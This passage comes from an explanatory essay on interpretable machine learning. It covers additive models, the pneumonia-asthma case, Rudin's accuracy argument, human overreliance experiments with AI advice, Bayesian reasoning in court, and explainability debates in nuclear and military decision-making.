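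The recommended minimum monitoring time is 1 hour for a total score of 0, 12 hours for 1, and 24 hours for 2 or more. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes including the score in hospital EEG reports to guide how long patients are monitored. People may also be tempted to use such an easy score for other purposes, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* warns against using it alone to predict recovery or death.

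### Additive models

A point score treats all patients over a cut-off age alike. An additive model can follow the risk more closely, because each input has its own curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model reads the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights to a constant:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the outcome, $x_1$ might be the patient's age, and $f_1$ is the curve for age. A curve can bend, so both a low and a high body temperature can raise the risk. Some versions include terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$, each of which a developer can display as a coloured grid.

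The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft, is a widely used additive model. Training starts with a flat curve for each input. The training program takes one input, such as age, and makes a small correction that reduces the current errors, such as slightly raising the score of everyone over 80. It repeats this for each input in turn, cycling through all of them thousands of times. An input's final curve is the sum of its corrections. The model is readable because each correction involves only one input or one chosen pair, whereas opaque models such as XGBoost, which also learn through many small corrections, can involve several inputs in a single correction.

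An invented model of death from pneumonia starts with a constant of −2.2. A patient's age adds 0.9, fast breathing adds 0.3, and asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.4, which means a risk of 20%. The doctor can see every contribution, including that asthma lowers the predicted risk, a surprising result taken from a real case.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

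Another team had trained a program to learn readable rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But patients with asthma were likely to go to hospital early, and hospitals often put them straight into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

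The pattern in the data was real, but it existed only because of the treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers judged the neural network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its graphs showed the asthma effect and similar effects for chest pain and heart disease. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a conference talk about the work, suggests that people with these conditions probably watch their breathing more closely, reach a doctor sooner and receive more aggressive treatment. The researchers believe that the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain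 and heart disease patterns, but nobody knew at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. If the researchers had fixed only the asthma problem in the network and released it, the other two problems would have remained.

The additive model is easy to correct. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes two ways. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or developers can add a variable for the care each patient received and retrain the model. The retrained model would probably learn that asthma itself raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates the first correction and calls it conservative, since it gives patients with asthma an average risk when their true risk may be higher. In the invented model, removing the asthma term of −0.4 raises the patient's risk from 20% to 27%. If asthma should add 0.3, the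 correct risk is 33%.

*GAM Changer* (2021), which describes a tool for making such edits, also found oddities in the age curve. The predicted probability of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87 and was lower for patients over 100 than for those 20 years younger. A doctor can use the tool to replace the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87.

A correction like this can make the model look less accurate, because the test patients with asthma also had intensive treatment and a model that assigns them average risk will predict their survival less well. A developer who looked only at the AUC might put the dangerous term back. The correction also depends on the expert's knowledge, and a doctor can just as easily write a mistaken belief into the model.

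Training on the same data would also push a network to learn that asthma lowers risk, but the network would have no asthma curve for a doctor to notice. A tester could still find the effect by switching the asthma input on and off for many patients and comparing the predictions, and could test each input this way if there were only a few dozen named inputs. But in a network the effect of asthma can depend on all the other inputs, so a harmless average could hide a dangerous effect in one group of patients. The network would also have no single term that someone could delete to remove the effect. Caruana (2017) argued in a keynote talk that even an AUC of 0.95 does not make a medical model safe to use, and that an expert must be able to understand and edit it first.

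### DARPA's chart and Rudin's reply

The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s gave up accuracy for a model they could understand. Many people assume that this trade-off is always necessary, and a chart from DARPA has helped to spread the idea. The chart appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for companies and universities interested in DARPA's programme, and it plots types of model by accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is the most accurate and the least explainable, and decision trees are the reverse. Bayesian networks, also called Bayesian belief nets, come in between on both measures.

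The slides label the explainability scale "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for their later version of the chart. The positions illustrate an opinion and don't come from measurements on any dataset. Gunning and Aha's chart ranks Bayesian networks as fairly explainable, but the text of the same article lists probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, among the opaque techniques.

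Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. She says that when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared inputs, complex models often predict no better than simple ones. She also objects to judging models on a fixed dataset, because in practice developers study the results, improve the data and train again. A readable model makes that easier, as it did in her work on New York's electrical grid, so it may end up more accurate than an opaque model that initially predicted better.

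The stroke study is a fair test of her claim, since Letham and colleagues ran many methods on the same patients:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Newer version of CHADS₂ | 0.677 |
| Decision trees, built greedily (two programs) | 0.704 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
| Support vector machine (opaque) | 0.753 |
| Single Bayesian rule list | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.767 |
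| Random forest (opaque) | 0.774 |
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC 0.018 higher than the single rule list's. Given 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one who had a stroke and one who didn't, the forest would rank the stroke patient as higher risk in about 18 more pairs than the list would. The readable models differed more from one another. Replacing the newer version of CHADS₂ with the rule list would improve AUC more than four times as much as then replacing the list with the forest.

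On the pneumonia data, *GAM Changer* reports an AUC of 0.853 for the additive model, 0.850 for XGBoost and 0.845 for a random forest, so the additive model lost no accuracy. Angelino and colleagues found that short rule lists were as accurate as random forests at predicting rearrest, and at predicting whether police would find a weapon on someone they stopped and searched. On data from Broward County, Florida, their lists were also about as accurate as COMPAS.

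These results support Rudin, but she co-wrote the stroke and rearrest studies, and researchers may tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with. The comparisons were also mostly with forests and boosted trees, not deep networks. According to the AAAS summary, additive models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, but that claim comes from people who develop additive models. Neural networks for tabular data, such as TabPFN, have also improved since these comparisons. A hospital choosing a model now should train an additive model and a strong opaque one on its own data and compare their accuracy.

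### Why noisy problems suit simple models

Rudin argues that these results arise because many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely at least one is readable. D'Amour and colleagues warned that, with so many models fitting the data, training may produce one with a bad rule. Rudin sees the same abundance as a chance for people to choose a good one.

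Simple and complex models are more likely to be almost equally accurate when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a complex model always predicts the more likely outcome for each patient, while a simple model does so for 90% of patients and predicts the less likely outcome for the other 10%. If the more likely outcome happens 99% of the time, the complex model is right in 99% of cases and the simple one in 89.2%. If outcomes depend mostly on unrecorded factors, so that the more likely one happens only 60% of the time, the figures are 60% and 58%. With the same predictions, the gap shrinks from almost 10 percentage points to 2. In practice it may be smaller still, because a complex model trained on noisy data can fit patterns that are due to chance.

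Rearrest, stroke and death from pneumonia are all noisy in this way. A readable model does well when noise hides the complicated parts of the truth, but also when the truth is simple. Letham and colleagues also tested their method on finished games of noughts and crosses, where the task is to tell whether X has won. This task has no noise, and the rule list found the eight winning lines and was right every time. The random forest was right 99% of the time and a greedy decision tree 90%.

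The argument doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for a given problem. Someone has to search for one, and programs can now do some of the searching. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every rule list that is nearly as good as the best one. Doctors could then choose the list whose conditions they find clearest or easiest to check. *Fairwashing* (2019) warns that a company with a biased opaque model could use similar tools to search through many rule lists that roughly match the model's decisions, and publish the one that makes the model look fairest.

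### Pictures, sound and language

The evidence for Rudin's claim comes mainly from tabular data. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* limits its claim about additive models to problems with a "moderate number" of meaningful inputs. Images don't meet this condition because a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

An additive model of X-rays would need a curve for the brightness of each pixel. If the patient stood slightly to the left, every curve would apply to the wrong part of the body. Adding terms for pairs of pixels wouldn't help much, because an image with a million pixels has about 500 billion pairs. Additive models of text have the same problem. If a model adds a fixed amount for each word in a doctor's note, the word "pneumonia" raises the score in "no sign of pneumonia" as much as in "severe pneumonia". Additive models leave out how the meaning of a pixel or word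 depends on the others, but deep networks can learn this.

Image labels also contain less noise that could hide the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. Experts looking at a clear photograph almost always agree about whether it shows a dog, so a model that misses the complicated patterns will make many avoidable mistakes.

Rudin has helped to develop partly readable networks for such tasks. One compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. When it identifies a bird's species, for example, it can show a similar head or wing from a training picture. But a deep network still computes how similar the parts are, and people can't read how it does that. They also can't read how concept bottleneck models compute their concept scores.

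The seizure score only combines findings that a neurologist has already made from the EEG. An EEG is a complicated signal, and recognising the patterns in it takes extensive training, so the score is less of an exception than it seems. Much of a readable model's accuracy can come from difficult work that people did before the model received its inputs. A comparison with a deep network that takes the raw signal as input should count that work against the readable model.

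### Where readability breaks down

A rule list is readable only while a person can remember the earlier lines. Letham and colleagues also produced a list for passengers on the Titanic. Its first line gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, and its second gives third-class passengers 44%. The second line applies only to women and children, because the first has already covered the men, but someone who read it alone would think that 44% of all third-class passengers survived. This is easy to spot in a list of four lines, but a reader on the fiftieth line of a longer list would have to keep 49 exceptions in mind.

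Additive models have a similar limit. A model with 50 inputs has 50 curves and 1,225 possible pair terms. A regulator with a few weeks could study several hundred graphs, but an operator couldn't check them during an emergency. The operator could look at just the largest contributions for one patient, but many small ones not shown might together outweigh them.

Correlated inputs can make the individual curves in an additive model misleading. Suppose two blood tests always give the same reading, $x$, and the risk score should rise by $x$. The model could give each test a curve of $x/2$, or give one a curve of $2x$ and the other a curve of $-x$, and its predictions would be the same. A doctor who saw the falling curve might think that a high reading on that test protects the patient. The small steps in an explainable boosting machine tend to share the effect between the two tests, which avoids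 the false minus sign but makes each test look half as important as it is. Real tests rarely agree perfectly, but the more closely they agree, the less the data can determine the separate curves. Developers can reduce the problem by removing one of the tests or showing the two together.

Even a stable, accurate curve doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the input. Angelino and colleagues write that their rule lists are only predictive and are unsuitable for making policy, because they are not causal models and don't account for some mistakes being worse than others. *GAM Changer* and *Interpretability, Then What?* both say that finding the true effect of age on pneumonia would take further causal experiments.

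An operator can work out exactly what would change an additive model's output, but a change that lowers the predicted risk may not help the patient. If fast breathing adds 0.3 to a pneumonia patient's score, a sedative that slows the breathing will lower the predicted risk of death. The sedative won't cure the infection, and it could make the patient worse.

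## What people do with the explanations they are given

A doctor can read every curve in an additive model and still follow the model when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Measuring this requires experiments with people. Researchers give them decisions to make, include some wrong advice, and count how often they accept it. The results suggest that readable models and explanations help people less than designers expect, and sometimes make errors harder to notice.

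### Guessing apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, with help from a model that multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added the results.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

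After practising on ten apartments, participants were tested on twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so that version was the most simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-input model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was generally more accurate than they were. People who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions.

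The later experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model and again afterwards. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at \$1.0 million, sees a prediction of \$1.4 million and settles on \$1.1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.25. On average, participants gave about the same weight to advice from the two-input model with visible weights as to advice from the eight-input model with hidden ones. But people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment for themselves. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual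 apartments. With the note, seeing the model's weights no longer made people noticeably worse at correcting its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the model's weights gave them too much to read. Their participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. An experienced nurse is more likely to notice an unusual patient, but also has less time. A hospital could copy both of the study's remedies by asking nurses to record their own judgement before they see the model's output, and by marking cases unlike those in the training data.

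### When to override a model

An operator can improve on a model only by overriding it in the right cases. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and an operator overrides 100 of its answers. If 30 of the model's overridden answers were wrong, the operator corrects 30 errors and introduces 70, so the final score falls to 860. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. An explanation therefore has to help operators tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones, not just raise or lower their trust in it.

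In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI system. They recruited about 1,600 people online to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The system was about as accurate as the participants, so each had a good chance of catching the other's mistakes. People working with the system did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right.

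Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to show gains when the people alone outperformed the AI system alone, and losses when the system outperformed the people. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference.

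These averages cover very different tasks, so they don't prove that a particular explanation will fail. But given these results, a vendor who claims that explanations make an operator more accurate should have to show it on the operator's own task, against a comparison group that gets the same outputs without explanations.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Professionals might use explanations better than the public does. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

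The researchers then showed them predictions from an AI model. Some predictions came from a version with a deliberate bias, which might, for example, give any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
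|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard one did good, and the heatmaps did not clearly reduce that harm. The difference of about 2 points with heatmaps could easily be due to chance, although the study can't rule out a real benefit of up to about 7 points. The clinicians would have had to work out from a coloured patch on an X-ray that the model was responding to age. A sentence such as "this model gives everyone over 80 a high risk of pneumonia" would have been much easier to use, but someone would first have to discover the bias.

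The form of an explanation can affect people's decisions. In a 2024 study by Drew Prinster and colleagues, 220 doctors read chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI system. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw example images of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes were right about 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw examples. When the advice was wrong, only about a quarter were right with either kind of explanation. The boxes also made doctors decide faster, which is useful only when the advice is right.

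Language models now give advice with fluent written reasoning. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, so the training evidently did not protect them fully. The trial had no group that saw the advice without its reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning made the errors more persuasive. The doctors also had about 12 minutes per case, much longer than an operator gets in an emergency, and good experiments on explanations under that kind of time pressure are still scarce.

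### Counting cases

Most people find probabilities hard to combine, which is another problem for readable Bayesian models. Psychologists have found that people do better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in a single imagined group. The earlier disease example used them to compare 90 true positive results with 891 false ones. With percentages, the reader has to remember that the test's 90% detection rate applies to the few people who have the disease and its 9% false-positive rate to the many who don't.

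The plant alarm works in the same way. In 10,000 checks, the alarm sounds about 437 times:

| | Leak | No leak | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | 5 | 248 | 253 |
| Working sensor | 90 | 94 | 184 |
| All checks with an alarm | 95 | 342 | 437 |

The table lets an operator see explaining away without a formula. Of the 437 alarms, 95 (22%) come with a leak. If the self-test confirms a fault, only the first row applies, and 5 of its 253 alarms (2%) come with a leak. If the self-test rules out a fault, 90 of the remaining 184 alarms (49%) do.

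In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students a range of such problems. The students found the right answer by correct reasoning 16% of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used natural frequencies. In a later study with 48 doctors, the figures were 10% and 46%. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs estimated typical rates of about 4% and 24%. Natural frequencies help a great deal, but three out of four people may still get the answer wrong.

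These experiments test whether people can do a calculation that a Bayesian network would do for them. The network's operator has the easier job of understanding why the answer came out as it did, and counts may help more with that than the experiments' success rates suggest. Counts become less useful when there are many causes, because the table gets too long to read.

### Building the network in a group

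People may understand a Bayesian network better if they build it themselves. BARD, a web program funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, takes beginners through the process in small steps. It uses the Delphi method, in which people first work alone, then see each other's answers and revise their own. This should stop the most confident person from deciding everything. The group chooses the variables, draws the arrows and estimates the probabilities, and the software does the calculation and helps write up the result.

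In a large trial by Nicole Cruz and colleagues (2020), people who used BARD on their own found the correct Bayesian answers significantly more often than people who had only general training in reasoning about probability. Other early trials suggested that building a network and working in a group each helped, and that the benefits added up.

Members of the BARD project ran these trials, and the problems suited Bayesian networks. Real analysts often have to decide which variables matter and have no reliable figures for them. The method also takes hours. It could help engineers design a plant's alarm network or help train the people who will use it, but it could not help an operator who has just heard the alarm.

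### Bayes' rule before a jury

The English criminal case *R v Adams*, in the 1990s, tested how far ordinary people can be expected to reason this way. The only evidence against Denis Adams, who was accused of rape, was a DNA match. The victim did not pick him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The prosecution put the probability that a random man would match at 1 in 200 million. The defence called a statistician, Peter Donnelly, who taught the jurors Bayes' rule so that they could weigh the match against the other evidence.

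Donnelly's illustration shows what the jurors had to do. It started with odds of 1 to 200,000 that a particular local man was the attacker. The victim's failure to identify Adams might be nine times as likely if he was innocent (90% against 10%), and the alibi twice as likely (50% against 25%):

$$\frac{1}{200{,}000} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 200{,}000{,}000 \approx 56$$

Odds of 56 to 1 mean a 98% probability of guilt. But the defence argued that the match probability could be as high as 1 in 2 million, which would make the odds about 0.56 to 1 and the probability of guilt only 36%.

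The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the judge had not properly explained how jurors who didn't want to use Bayes' rule should weigh the evidence. At the retrial, jurors received a questionnaire to help them enter their own numbers, and convicted him again. The court rejected a second appeal and said such methods should not be used for evidence of this kind. It held that jurors should weigh evidence by discussion and common sense, and that precise-looking figures could hide the personal judgements behind them.

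That objection applies to the plant's probability tables too, where 0.50 may be one engineer's guess. However, a juror who relies on common sense also judges how much the alibi counts, and nobody can see or check that judgement. The calculation at least shows that the verdict could depend on the disputed match probability. The court had better reason to doubt that twelve people could learn the method during a trial and apply it to a single case. A plant can train its operators for weeks and test whether they understood.

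### Exercises with nuclear decisions

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes two tabletop exercises for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, with experts from China, France, Russia, the UK and the US. Many participants chose traditional systems over AI for both data analysis and early warning, though younger participants seemed more willing to trust AI. Saltini suggests that leaders may fall back on simpler information in a crisis because AI adds to data overload.

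Trust also depended on what people already believed. Participants who leaned towards escalation were more likely to accept advice to escalate, and those who were reluctant tended to disregard it. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes similar observations from the network's later workshop. One participant said of an AI output, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Groups were more likely to set aside an output that contradicted their views than to investigate it, and few thought that users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. Participants also said that clear graphs made outputs seem credible even when nobody could see how the system had reached them.

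Some of this behaviour is reasonable. By Bayes' rule, someone with good grounds for thinking an attack unlikely should doubt a warning more than someone without them. The mistake is to treat agreement as new evidence when it isn't. Suppose an officer studies a satellite image and puts the probability of an attack at 20%. An AI system then analyses the same image and warns of an attack. If the officer treats this as an independent warning with a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability rises to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about the enemy. The participants in Saltini's exercises wanted separate warning systems that don't all depend on the same AI data, which would help prevent this error.

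Both sets of findings come from discussion and role play, so they are weak evidence about how often such mistakes happen. In the 2026 workshop, each group played the same crisis three times, first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation, and finally with added warnings about bias. Because the order was fixed, any improvement in the last round could have come from practice. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) points out that much of what people claim to know about AI in nuclear crises rests on theory and historical analogy. He recommends simpler war games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI advice.

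### Reaction time and complacency

An explanation is no use to someone who has no time to read it. Ramchurn told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that it is irresponsible to make people decide alongside machines that react in less than a second. He also warned of complacency among drone pilots, who get tired, let the machine decide while the risk is low, and are then unprepared when danger suddenly arises. The operator in the Tempe crash had similarly stopped watching the road.

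A small survey experiment supports the point about complacency. Its 113 participants, most with no relevant expertise, had under two minutes to judge each of five invented crises between the US and North Korea. In the last crisis, the warning data looked fairly harmless, but some participants had an AI system that gave a 67% probability of attack and recommended striking first. Among participants whose AI system had been reliable in the first four crises, 31% launched a strike, compared with 9% of those who had seen theirs fail badly once and 9% of those with no AI system. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may simply have trusted a source with a good record, whether human or AI. Still, showing operators a failure during training takes little effort, and it worked here without any explanation of the system.

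Even when a person has to approve each decision, they may barely check it. Rautenbach cites reports that Israeli officers sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, and confirmed only that the target was male. The reports rely on unnamed officers and remain largely unverified. If the reports are accurate, the officers had too little time to use even a good explanation.

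Van Diggelen told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee about what he called prior control, in which a person thinks through what might happen and gives the machine instructions for each situation before it starts. This gives people time to think, but they have to predict how the machine will behave in situations they may not have seen. They therefore need to understand the system in general, whereas most explanation methods explain one output at a time.

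### Whether to require explanations

If explanations often fail to improve decisions, regulators might do better to require evidence that a system works instead. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Medicine has also adopted treatments because of convincing theories that turned out to be wrong. London concludes that doctors should judge an AI system by careful tests of its accuracy and reliability in a specific use, and should not reject an accurate system just because nobody can explain it.

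The comparison is imperfect because aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, while a network's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner. London could reply that the hospital should then repeat the tests. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk is a harder case. It was accurate on past patients, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Doctors found the danger by reading a rule, before any patients were harmed. A trial in which some hospitals used the model to choose whom to admit could also have exposed it, but only after patients had come to harm.

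Testing is also impractical when failures must be extremely rare. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. It therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses, and the tests must resemble real use. A nuclear warning system can't be tested this way because there aren't thousands of real attacks to test it on. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, argues that opacity is one of several reasons why current deep networks are unfit for nuclear decisions, because people can't verify a prediction under severe time pressure. She also proposes a rule that doesn't depend on explanations: a failure of the AI system must never lead to catastrophe. A warning system could meet this rule only if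 independent systems and people could catch its errors in time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense want more than the tests London asks for. Both treat explainability as a factor in responsible use, according to Wood (2024) in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. Wood thinks they overrate it, because many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and soldiers can use them responsibly if they can predict when the weapons will work. When a weapon acts without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. Any list of explanations prepared beforehand would either be too long to use or leave out situations the weapon might meet.

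When a person does supervise the weapon, Wood argues, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, while a full one takes too long to read in combat and may require an engineer's training to understand. Explanations could also persuade commanders that anyone with general training can supervise any system. He would rather have soldiers train with one particular system until they know how it tends to behave, and he compares this to working with animals in combat. He thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes.

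The experiments with doctors and apartment prices give some support to Wood's doubts about explanations in use, although none involved combat. His alternative, training with the system, also needs testing. Training teaches soldiers how a system behaves in the conditions they train in, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Similarly, a team that had used the COVID-19 detectors for months at one hospital would have learned to trust them, with no warning that the detectors relied on markers that another hospital doesn't use.

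Wood's dilemma also applies mainly to explanations of opaque systems. If a system follows a ten-line rule list, a commander can read the list before the mission and work out what the system will do, without needing a separate explanation for every possible situation. That would give van Diggelen's prior control a sound basis. However, a weapon that has to recognise a vehicle from a camera image can't do so with ten readable rules, so its operators would still depend on tests for that part.
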